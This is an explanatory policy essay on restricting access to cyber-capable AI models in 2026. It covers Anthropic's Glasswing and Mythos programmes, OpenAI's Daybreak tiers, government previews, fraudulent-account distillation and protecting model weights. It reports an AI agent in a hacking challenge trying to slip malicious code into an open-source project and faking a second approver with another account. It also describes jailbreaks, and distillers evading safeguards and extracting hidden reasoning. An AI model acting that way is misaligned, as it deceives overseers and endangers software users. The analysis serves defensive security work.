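According to Anthropic, the model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the problem. The developers patched both flaws. By 22 May, Anthropic said, its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and several partners were finding bugs over ten times faster than before.

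*Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (Tolomia, 2026) describes the programme's growth in June. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports the latest count of findings, dated 6 October. Partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and Anthropic found another 5,500 in its own scans of open-source software up to October. More than 33,000 of the total were critical or high in severity.

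All of these numbers come from Anthropic and its partners. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports that only 33 organisations supplied the data, and that they and others had released over 9,300 patches. That is about one patch for every 14 flaws. If each patch fixed a different serious flaw, more than two thirds of the serious flaws would still be open, though one patch can fix several. Anthropic believes the true impact is at least five times higher than the survey shows. This may be right, since most partners are missing from the data, but the organisations that answered may be the ones with the most to report.

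The figures for open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse, are easier to follow over time. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of flaws that its models have found in this software, which is often looked after by volunteers called maintainers. Coopersmith (2026) copied the dashboard's May totals to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, so later totals can be compared with them.

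| Open-source flaws, by Anthropic's count | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch rose from 6% to 12%, but the backlog tripled. Over those 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day, and about three a day were recorded as patched. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the November backlog even if Anthropic reported nothing more. The true picture is probably somewhat better, because many reports are recent, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and some flaws are too minor to be worth fixing. But even the recorded patches protect only people who have installed them.

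Anthropic said in May that a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average, compared with 45 days in the illustrative example. But that average leaves out flaws still waiting for a patch, and maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported by then. Seven months after the launch, most of the reported open-source flaws had been found but not fixed, like the example's flaws on day 20.

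It is also hard to say when the Glasswing window closed. In its June expansion post, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough for a general release. On 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. The statement and the release are compatible because the unsolved problem was how to stop attackers without stopping everyone else, and Fable 5 blocked work that could serve either attack or defence. Whether the release closed the window, 63 days after the Glasswing announcement, depends on whether a skilled attacker could get around those blocks.

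In October, Anthropic merged Glasswing into a permanent scheme for vetted security professionals. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that the company's generally available models still block most cyber work. Glasswing began as a temporary head start for defenders, but six months later Anthropic was still withholding these cyber abilities from ordinary users, with no date for releasing them.

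### What outside critics make of the numbers

The security company VulnCheck has followed the programme since April. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 442 entries credited to Anthropic in the CVE list, a public catalogue of known flaws. That is about 0.5% of the year's entries. VulnCheck knows of attackers exploiting only two of the 442, and takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. The number could also be low because defenders repaired the flaws in time, or because attackers had plenty of others to use.

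VulnCheck also reports that only 217 flaws have been fixed, and *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) repeats the figure. It comes from Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings, where details appear only after a waiting period. That delay is presumably why the figure is so far below the dashboard's 629. Neither number includes fixes that Glasswing partners made to their own products.

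Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a ledger entry that matches another of Anthropic's own findings. In another argument, VulnCheck misreads the rise in duplicates, from 2 in September to 1,670 in November, as evidence that other people are finding the flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. Flaws that somebody else had already reported have different labels, and they include some of the 419 entries that Anthropic withdrew. The duplicates do show that the model's raw output overstates the number of distinct flaws.

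In June, VulnCheck pointed out that attackers might find and exploit some of the same flaws before Anthropic reported them. That worry is still reasonable, because defenders lose part of their head start when flaws wait in a long queue.

### The executive order and the GPT-5.6 Sol preview

The US government joined the process on 2 June 2026 through an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* describes the order as a framework under which the government can vet the most advanced systems for national security risks for up to 30 days before public release. Developers take part voluntarily. RUSI adds that a classified threshold determines which models the framework covers, and that the government sees a model before any other trusted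 partner.

Government officials may find dangers that a company has missed or would rather not mention. But 30 days is too short a head start for defenders, since in the illustrative example no fix ships until day 65. An exclusive preview could shorten the head start, because rivals keep working while officials hold the model. If a preview took the first 30 days of a 120-day window, the share of protected installations at the end would fall from 72% to 44%. The government could make up for some of this by immediately passing on the flaws it found.

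Ten days after the order, the government also compelled a developer to restrict access. On 12 June, the Commerce Secretary directed Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and to Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, for every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The reasons included a disputed jailbreak. Anthropic could not easily separate foreign users from American ones, so it suspended access for everyone.

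Two weeks later, at the Trump administration's request, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 unnamed customers that the administration had approved. OpenAI said that Sol was better at helping people find and fix flaws than at carrying out attacks, and that it did not cross OpenAI's own risk threshold, though combining it with other tools might create unforeseen risks. The company expected to widen access within weeks and objected to government approval becoming the long-term default. A preview that short is useful for testing a model and its safeguards with a few customers, but it would probably be too short for defenders to fix most of the flaws they found.

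### Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Cyber

Google followed on 30 September. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Google withheld Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, from the public for the time being. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that a select group of trusted defenders got it first through Google's Fairwind Program. Google said that Argon had found a critical flaw in software used by hospitals worldwide. A flaw like this may matter more than a thousand minor ones, but one example is little evidence of how much the programme as a whole has achieved.

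OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit flaws, on 5 November. It went to select customers of Daybreak Red, OpenAI's access tier for authorised security work such as simulated attacks. CNA reports these results, all of them OpenAI's own figures:

- OpenAI's researchers found 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its maker, classed as high severity.
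- The model helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers. Of these flaws, 588 were previously unknown.
- OpenAI reported 304 critical Linux findings to the maintainers and sent proposed patches with them.

Mozilla had begun to release fixes for its 81 flaws. It had already found and fixed 271 flaws in an earlier version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Some of the 81 may be in newer code, but the result suggests that a search with one model can miss flaws that the next model finds. If so, defenders would need early access to each new generation. OpenAI's release fits that pattern. On the day it gave GPT-6 Cyber to a few Daybreak Red customers, it opened the older GPT-5.6 Cyber to all of them. The rest were to get GPT-6 Cyber within weeks.

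The Linux exploits are useful because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real, so maintainers don't have to argue about it. They are also dangerous to keep, because a thief who copied 588 exploits for unknown flaws would not need the model. L should therefore count leaks of what the model has found as well as leaks of the model itself. Sending patches with the reports, as OpenAI did, eases the labour shortage that slowed Glasswing, provided maintainers can check the patches faster than they could write them.

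### The case for differential access

Policy researchers use the term differential access for deliberately giving defenders more of a dangerous ability, or giving it to them earlier. They argue that one developer's restrictions cannot keep cyber abilities from every attacker, because attackers can use open-weight models somewhat behind the frontier, steal a better model, or, if they are a large intelligence service, build their own. A developer that refuses everyone therefore holds back defenders more reliably than it does the most capable attackers. Differential access is meant to avoid a period when only attackers can use the new ability.

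How far a developer should restrict access depends on the risk. It should promote a fairly harmless tool to everyone, including people who would not have thought of using it. For a riskier tool, it should check who the users are and control what they can do. It should still give a few defenders, and no one else, access to the most dangerous abilities.

The developer also has to choose which defenders get the model first, based on how many other people depend on an organisation's security and whether it can use the model well without losing control of it. A company that makes an operating system meets both criteria, and each repair it makes protects all of its users. A rural hospital is critical to its patients but may have nobody who could run such a model. It would gain more from a trusted firm that tests its systems and tells it what to repair.

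Glasswing started with organisations of the first kind. Since August, Anthropic has also extended some of the benefit to organisations like the hospital. Its business customers can run Mythos 5 through Claude Security, which scans their code and returns a list of flaws and suggested patches. They cannot prompt the model directly, so they cannot ask it for an exploit. This applies least privilege to outputs and lets a developer help many more defenders without trusting all of them with the model.

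The argument's weakest assumption is that access leads to repairs. Companies seem to fix flaws in their own code reasonably well. Anthropic said that Claude Security's users had patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, using a model that was already publicly available. Volunteers who receive reports of flaws that others found have been much slower.

### Who chooses whom to protect

RUSI asks who sets the tiers of access, on what published criteria, and what anyone wrongly excluded can do about it. In 2026 the companies decided most of this and the US government decided the rest, partly by a threshold that outsiders could not see. The June cut-off showed that foreign customers could lose a model overnight. RUSI expects such episodes to push other countries towards building their own models or adopting open-weight ones, many of them Chinese. If that happens, restricted access would strengthen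 the competitors whose models end the defenders' head start.

Defenders of restricted access can reply that general release also affects who is protected, because it favours whoever can act fastest, often the attacker. RUSI accepts that there are good reasons for tiers and objects mainly to secret criteria and ad hoc decisions. It contrasts the US order with the EU's AI Act, a published law that sets out when officials may demand access to a model. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually take over large projects of this kind, and its June expansion included organisations outside the US. These replies answer the objection in principle, but an excluded organisation, such as a hospital in Chile, still has no one to appeal to.

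### Small maintainers

The first Glasswing partners included some of the world's richest companies, but volunteers write much of the software those partners rely on. Anthropic can reply that it scans open-source projects itself, lets maintainers apply for access, and in August added a $35 million fund for open-source security. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) lists open-source maintainers among those who may qualify for the merged programme.

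But many maintainers need time more than access to a model. Several told Anthropic in the spring that they were badly overstretched, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. The new fund consists of credits for using Claude, which can pay for scans and draft patches but not for volunteers' time. Anthropic has also begun to send more reports without an independent check. By November, it had sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports directly to maintainers, partly because some had asked for unchecked findings.

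Unchecked reports can leave maintainers, who have the least time, to sort real flaws from imaginary ones. VulnCheck looked at 34 published reports to curl, a widely used program for transferring data, from a scanning service that Anthropic launched in October. Curl's maintainers had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities, and had yet to assess the other nine. Outside security firms confirmed a much higher share of findings for Anthropic, 94.2%, but curl is only one project, and the firms count a bug as real even if the maintainer sees no reason to fix it. Paying people to check reports and write patches would probably help small projects more than giving them earlier access to a stronger model.

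### Fixes that reveal flaws

An attacker can compare the code before and after a patch to find the flaw and work out how to attack anyone who has not updated. An AI model speeds this up. In the illustrative example, fixes ship on day 65, but half of the installations remain exposed until day 95. During those 30 days, an attacker may not need a model as good as the defenders', because the patch has revealed where the flaw is, which is the hardest part of the search. The defenders' head start on that flaw largely ends when the fix comes out.

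The usual defence is to withhold the details of a flaw for a while. By convention, researchers disclose a flaw 90 days after finding it, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes first. Anthropic follows this convention and in the meantime publishes a hash of each finding, a short code computed from the report, so that it can later prove what it knew without revealing it now. But if the project is open source, anyone can still read the patch.

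Leaving the flaw alone would be worse if someone else is likely to find it, and that becomes more likely as models improve. The better remedy is to update faster. Software that updates itself can cut the 30 days to a few, but a hospital or power company may need weeks to test each patch before installing it. Glasswing has given such organisations more patches to test. One Palo Alto Networks release in the spring contained over five times as many as usual.

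### Whether existing models were already enough

The security writer Bruce Schneier disputes the premise for restricting Mythos. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he says it is untrue that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, and complains that Anthropic asks for trust while withholding the details. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, made a similar point about Fable 5 in June. He had reviewed Amazon's analysis of the model and found no risks that other public models, including Chinese ones, did not also pose. If they are right, C was roughly zero from the start, and restricting access mainly kept a useful tool from defenders outside the programme.

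Anthropic concedes that many public models can already find large numbers of flaws, but says they miss the most sophisticated ones and are worse at exploiting what they find. Some outside evidence supports a real difference. The 271 flaws Mozilla found were more than ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier version of Firefox, and the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks.

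The Mozilla comparison may exaggerate the difference, because engineers who have just received a famous new model probably search harder with it. A fairer test would give two equally skilled teams the same code, budget and time, but give one team the restricted model and the other the best public model. If the team with the public model found nearly as many flaws, the developer could immediately release the ability to find flaws and restrict only the ability to exploit them. The head start would then matter for fewer flaws, and defenders could start work on the others without asking permission.

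## Matching each user's access to verified need

Trusted access programmes apply least privilege to users by reserving certain capabilities or looser safeguards for verified people. A defender who needs a restricted capability has to ask for it, and the developer has to decide whether to trust them.

Developers want to know about the user because a request often does not reveal its purpose. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer who plans to fix the code or from someone who plans to break into a system that runs it. A safeguard based only on the wording of the request has to treat both people alike.

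### From application to revocation

OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot in February 2026 and now runs it under the name Daybreak. According to OpenAI's help page in late November, an individual applicant must be an adult with a paid account and must pass an identity check. An organisation may have to describe its security expertise, the work it wants to do and the account it will use. OpenAI decides whether to approve the request, and for which tier, based on the risk, the intended use and how much the applicant could improve other people's security. Buying a contract does not guarantee approval.

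The applicant also has to secure the account, because verifying the applicant's identity does little good if a thief can log in as them. From 1 June 2026, OpenAI required individuals who used its most permissive cyber models to adopt phishing-resistant login. Organisations could instead attest that their own login systems were phishing-resistant. A password or a texted code works for anyone who types it, so a thief can collect it on a fake login page and enter it on the real one. A security key is a small device that stores a secret and never reveals it. At each login, the real site sends a fresh challenge, and the key signs it with a signature tied to the site address in the browser. If the user is on a fake page, the address is wrong and the real site rejects the signature.

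OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) announced that all individual accounts in the programme would need a hardware key from September, and existing users had until 1 October to comply. Password login and the usual email recovery no longer work on these accounts, so a user who loses every key and recovery code may lose the account permanently.

An approved account still starts with standard safeguards. An administrator has to enable Daybreak for particular employees or projects, and in OpenAI's coding app the user then has to switch it on. API requests used to get the account's highest tier unless they specified otherwise. Starting with GPT-6.1 Terra, a request that doesn't specify Daybreak gets standard safeguards. This follows Saltzer and Schroeder's rule that access should depend on explicit permission, so a forgotten program in the security team's project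 no longer runs with looser safeguards by default.

OpenAI continues to monitor accounts after approving them and applies a stricter boundary to those it assesses as higher risk. For these users, Astra refuses a broader range of cyber requests and the monitors use more context. A developer can therefore reduce a suspicious user's access without closing the account, which is useful when the evidence is weak.

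Least privilege also limits how long access lasts. The October deadline served as a partial review, because individuals without a hardware key were to lose access. But the help page lists no expiry date for approvals. Employers have to remove staff who change jobs, and OpenAI has to notice if an approved company is sold or stops doing security work. Approvals that lapsed after a year would catch some of these cases but require more paperwork. Revoking access to a hosted model is technically easy, since the developer only has to change the account's permissions before its next request.

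### What each tier permits

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access as of May. Everyone could use GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Verified defenders could use the same model with fewer refusals for work such as analysing malware, reviewing code and checking that a patch works. A smaller group got a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, which also helped with penetration testing, where a security team attacks a system with the owner's permission.

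OpenAI illustrated the access levels with a published flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. When a user asked for a program to exploit the flaw, the default model refused and offered a scanner for vulnerable versions instead. With trusted access, GPT-5.5 wrote the exploit and a vulnerable practice server to try it on. It refused to run the exploit against a live website, but GPT-5.5-Cyber built a program to do that.

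OpenAI intended GPT-5.5-Cyber to refuse fewer hacking requests than GPT-5.5, but not to be much better at hacking. The access levels in May therefore mostly determined which requests the models would accept from each user. In August, OpenAI replaced those levels with two tiers above the default, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Red users got GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had also trained to be better at some kinds of attack.

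OpenAI tested how often each model would carry out advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access, as expected for a tier meant for defensive work. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the Red model, completed 95.0%. The older GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3%, and researchers had complained about its refusals. Almost all of the offensive help is in a single tier, so the vetting for Red has to be correspondingly good. In one of OpenAI's examples, the Red model agreed to write a tool that bypasses the Mac's password store and decrypts Chrome's cookies, the small files that keep people logged in to websites. Such a tool could help both intruders and testers who want to show a client what an intruder could take.

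By late November, access depended on the model as well as the tier:

| Model | No Daybreak access | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Available |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Available with separate approval |

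Blue customers were still waiting for Astra's advanced cyber abilities nearly three months after OpenAI said they would be next to get them. Individuals cannot apply for Red, although OpenAI has made some exceptions. The restriction excludes independent researchers, who find many serious flaws, but an organisation is easier to check than an individual and has more to lose if it breaks the rules.

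### Anthropic's two versions of one model

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users. Organisations can apply for Mythos through the Cyber Verification Program or, for biomedical research, the Life Sciences Verification Program.

According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), when one of Fable's classifiers blocks a request, an older model answers instead, either Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity or Opus 5 for biology. A user whose request is wrongly blocked therefore gets a weaker answer, which is usually better than none.

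Anthropic has also been narrowing what it blocks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company cut biology blocks by about 85% in August while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. In early tests, Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests and about 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, the old classifiers were blocking a lot of harmless work.

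With one set of weights, Anthropic has one model to train and one file to guard, and it can give or withdraw Mythos access by changing an account. But separating the two groups of users then depends mostly on the classifiers, and anyone who gets past them reaches much the same abilities that approved Mythos customers have. OpenAI's separately trained cyber models add another barrier, because GPT-5.6 Sol is itself trained to refuse. Blue access removes the system-level blocks around Sol, and the model still refused 98% of the advanced requests. That test used plain requests, however, so it does not show how well Sol's refusals would hold up against a determined jailbreaker.

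### What a verified identity proves

An identity check links an account to a person or a company. A security key shows that whoever started the session had the key. Neither can show who is typing an hour later. The owner may have shared the account, and malicious software on the owner's laptop can use a session that is already open. When the customer is an organisation, the developer mostly checks the organisation and relies on it to choose suitable employees.

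Programs that use the API send an API key with each request instead of requiring someone to touch a security key. An API key is a long string of text that normally works for anyone who has it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters who stole such a key from one victim and used it for about three weeks to attack others. OpenAI checks that API requests for GPT-6 Cyber come from network addresses on an approved list, so a stolen key alone should not be enough to gain access.

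Verifying a user's identity also doesn't show that they have permission to attack a particular target. OpenAI's rules allow tests only on systems that the user owns or has explicit authority to test, but when a user asks a model to break into a website, the only evidence of permission may be the user's own claim. The developer could require proof, much as companies that issue website certificates ask applicants to show that they control a site by publishing a code on it. OpenAI says that broader access will require more confidence about which systems people are targeting and whether their work is authorised.

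Intent is harder to check than identity or authority, even when the developer can read the whole conversation. Anthropic found researchers in state-supported programmes using Claude to redesign toxins. Their stated aims included finding new painkillers, but the same work could produce weapons. Anthropic's classifier let most of the requests through by design, because it targets known biological weapons. Anthropic concluded that the only safe way to offer frontier biological capabilities is through trusted user programmes. These would help against applicants who use false identities, as some of these researchers did, but less against a scientist with a real name, a real laboratory and a military sponsor. Still, people who have given their real names have something to lose, and investigators have a name to start from.

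### Distillation through fraudulent accounts

The best evidence that people can evade account checks at scale comes from distillation, which is copying a model by training another on its answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) reported that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used resellers who opened accounts in bulk. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with ordinary customers' requests. New accounts replaced the ones Anthropic banned.

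Anthropic has tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and startup offers, the routes fraudsters most often used to set up accounts. Trusted access carries the same risk, because any special route for deserving users gives other people a reason to pretend to be them.

The September report attributed much larger campaigns to Chinese companies:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts mentioned |
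|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in one of two pools |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | No figure |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 |

These campaigns add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly 12 times the February total, though some of the increase may come from better detection. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent almost 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account. A programmer running several coding agents might also reach that rate, so a per-account limit low enough to stop Alibaba would have hurt some honest customers. Anthropic had to look for patterns across accounts instead, and when it banned one pool of accounts, Alibaba moved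 its traffic to the other.

The figures and attributions come from Anthropic, which competes with these companies and supports export controls that would slow them down, so outside confirmation would be valuable. In February, Anthropic said other companies had corroborated some of its findings, but it did not name them.

The accounts in these campaigns had passed only weak checks, such as having a working email address and a payment card. Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which users need approval to access. Stronger checks may have kept the distillers out, or the public models may have given them enough of what they wanted. The report would also omit any attempts that Anthropic did not detect.

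Zhipu's campaign gives more direct evidence that restricting a model's answers can protect it when account checks fail. The company tried to distill Fable's cyber abilities, but Fable's safeguards spoiled the attempt. Zhipu's staff then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American developer's best model because they judged the safeguards on those models to be weaker.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported in October that new methods had cut the data distillers collected by around 90% to 99%. Distillers particularly want the model's reasoning, which teaches a new model how to solve problems. Claude had been returning a coded reference in place of its full reasoning, so that a program could continue a conversation without seeing the reasoning. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references and got Claude to turn them back into text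 in new conversations. Anthropic has since blocked two things that few honest users needed to do: reusing reasoning across conversations or accounts, and using the API to edit the text that comes before the reasoning.

The new defences still burden legitimate users. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that several developers had to change their software and that, since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests, including some blocked by mistake. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* gives Anthropic's false positive rate as less than 0.1%. If that applied to every request, a service with 100 million requests a day could wrongly block up to 100,000 of them. Anthropic measured the improvement itself and admits it doesn't know how long the defences will hold.

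### Wrong refusals and wrong admissions

A stricter check keeps out more attackers but also more defenders. Suppose 10,000 people apply for a tier, of whom 1% are attackers and the rest are defenders. A basic check refuses 10% of the defenders and admits 5% of the attackers. A strict check, which asks for more documents and references, refuses 30% of the defenders and admits 2% of the attackers. The table also shows what happens if 10% of the applicants are attackers.

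| Illustrative result for 10,000 applicants | Defenders refused | Attackers admitted |
|---|---|---|
| 1% attackers, basic check | 990 | 5 |
| 1% attackers, strict check | 2,970 | 2 |
| 10% attackers, basic check | 900 | 50 |
| 10% attackers, strict check | 2,700 | 20 |

When 1% of the people checked are attackers, about nine in ten of those refused by the basic check are defenders. The strict check keeps out three more attackers but also refuses 1,980 more defenders, or 660 for each additional attacker kept out. It is worth using only if admitting one attacker does more than 660 times as much harm as refusing one defender. When 10% are attackers, the ratio falls to 60 defenders for each additional attacker.

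A strict check would almost certainly be a mistake for a tier that helps people review code. A wrongly refused defender leaves flaws open that someone else may find, while an attacker who is admitted gains little beyond what public models already offer. With a model that writes exploits for unknown flaws in Linux, one attacker could do enormous damage, and more attackers would apply for access. This difference in risk is a good reason to have several tiers rather than one strict check for everybody.

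Wrongly approving one account can also give many people access. Anthropic found that a reseller was using a single account, opened with a randomly generated email address, to serve more than a dozen unrelated customers. The account exchanged tens of thousands of messages within days. One customer had Claude draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox.

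Developers can reduce the harm from both kinds of mistake. A wrongly refused defender loses less if the default model is still useful and the developer reconsiders the decision quickly. Monitoring limits the harm from a wrongly admitted attacker if it leads the developer to revoke access after a day instead of a month. Anthropic says it banned some distillation accounts within two hours of the start of a campaign. A developer that can reliably act this quickly can take the risk of admitting more people. But it needs to see what they are doing, which is difficult under zero data retention. Anthropic is testing a system with some business customers that monitors prompts and answers stored in the customer's own infrastructure.

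### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

After the US directive in June, Anthropic revoked access for every user of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at once. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported their return on 1 July. Anthropic had added a classifier to Fable 5 that it said blocked the jailbreak behind the directive in over 99% of cases.

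Anthropic could withdraw the models because, unlike OpenAI with GPT-2, it had not published the weights. The withdrawal gave it time to repair a safeguard while nobody could use the reported jailbreak on these models. Anthropic could not take back anything users had already obtained, such as an exploit or a list of flaws.

Americans lost access too, because a developer can revoke access selectively only if it has recorded the relevant facts about its users. If Anthropic had verified every user's nationality, Americans could have kept their access. But the company would have had to collect identity documents from a vast number of people, most of whom wanted nothing dangerous. Those records would also have made it easier for a government to cut off only one country's users, with less protest from the company's other customers.

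Defenders lost access to Mythos 5 along with everyone else, although nobody had accused them of misuse. A security team that relies on one hosted model can lose access because of a fault in a safeguard it does not use, or a dispute between the developer and a government. The team can reduce the disruption by keeping another supplier's model ready and occasionally running its real tasks on it. Verified users of restricted models have fewer alternatives, since each developer approves its own customers and a new application takes time. Planned withdrawals are easier to manage. For example, OpenAI has announced that it will remove GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API on 1 February 2027 and has told customers to move to a newer cyber model before then.

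## Restricting who and what can reach the model weights

Withdrawing a model, as Anthropic did in June, does not stop a thief who has already copied the weights from using it. The thief can run the model without an account, without the developer's servers, and therefore without its classifiers. The model's trained refusals are part of the stolen weights, but the thief can train them away with a tiny fraction of the computing power used in the original training. According to the research institute RAND, stolen weights give an attacker a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them."

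Theft of the weights would also defeat Anthropic's separation of a public model from a restricted one. Fable and Mythos have the same weights, so someone who copied them from a server running the public model would also have the restricted model.

Someone who steals a model's weights still needs hardware to run it. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which is more than 12 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each can hold. A criminal group could rent enough processors by the hour, so the cost limits how much it can use the model more than whether it can use it at all. Stolen weights also go out of date because the thief gets no later versions, but this offers little protection if the model can find software flaws that nobody will repair for years.

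### Fewer copies and fewer readers

A thief needs only the worst-guarded copy of the weights, so a developer should keep as few copies as it can. Copies accumulate during training, when the developer regularly saves checkpoints (snapshots of the weights), and afterwards in research, backups and serving. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, says that some researchers still keep weights on their own machines and laptops, and expects developers to increasingly confine weights to data centres. Deleting stray copies prevents careless losses, such as weights on a laptop left on a train.

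A popular model needs many copies because every group of servers that answers requests has to load the weights. Anthropic served Claude Opus 4.6 through its own service and three cloud platforms, according to its Risk Report of February 2026. To stop further copies from spreading, the company uses technical rules that block anyone from writing weights to storage outside its security perimeter.

Some internal versions of a model are more dangerous if stolen than the public version. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on companies' internal models, lists versions trained without refusals, which a thief would not have to remove, as well as versions trained to maximise dangerous abilities and versions that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave. The essay recommends strengthening protection for these models first, and warns that a developer may never evaluate the risk of a small research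 version because nobody plans to release it. Starting with these models is sensible because developers can restrict access more tightly to a model that 20 people use than to one that serves millions.

The developer can also reduce the number of people who may read the weights file. Most employees only need to send requests to the model. Suppose each person with read access has a 0.1% chance per year of losing control of their login, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does so within a year is 63% with 1,000 readers and about 5% with 50.

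Limiting access to a few people is not enough if many programs can also read the weights. An attacker who finds a flaw in the serving software can use that software's access without any employee's login. Administrators are another weak point because people who assign permissions can often assign them to themselves.

### Short-lived logins and second approvals

Anthropic requires users of privileged cloud accounts to log in again every hour, so a stolen login token soon stops working. It also requires hardware security keys and company-managed devices, and rejects sensitive operations from outside approved network locations, so a thief can't use a valid token from his own computer.

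These measures fail if an attacker controls an employee's approved laptop, because the attacker can wait for the employee to log in and then use the session. Anthropic tries to prevent this by allowing only pre-approved software to run on employees' devices. An attacker could still exploit a flaw in an approved program, such as the browser.

Two-person approval requires a second employee to agree before anyone gets access to the weights, so one stolen login or one angry employee is no longer enough to reach them. However, an approver who handles 20 requests a day may stop reading them, and two employees can conspire. The approver also agrees in advance and may not see what the other employee does with the access. Finally, people cannot approve every routine read of the file, because servers have to load the weights automatically when they restart.

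AI agents make it important to check that the two approvers are people. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute ran a hacking challenge 122 times with internet access, and in one run an agent tried to slip malicious code into a real open-source project. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's review of the company document of the same name, reports that the agent used a second account to fake someone else's approval of the change. A system that only counts accounts would have accepted this. A developer can make the trick much harder by requiring each approver to touch their own hardware key.

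### Encryption and narrow interfaces

If stored weights are encrypted, someone who steals a disk or finds a badly configured backup can't read them without the key. But a server has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and an attacker who controls that server can copy them from its memory, unless the processor supports confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in memory as well.

Encryption also makes the key a target. A typical key is only 32 bytes long, so no practical limit on outgoing traffic would stop a thief from sending it out. The thief would still need the encrypted file, which may be easier to get if staff assume it is safe to expose because it is encrypted. A developer can keep the master key in a dedicated device that never releases it, and record every request to use the key.

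Narrow interfaces let people work with the weights without reading them. A serving program, for example, can accept text and return text, with no command for returning a file. Researchers can submit an experiment to computers that have access to the weights and get back the scores. This applies Shevlane's concept of structured access to the developer's own staff.

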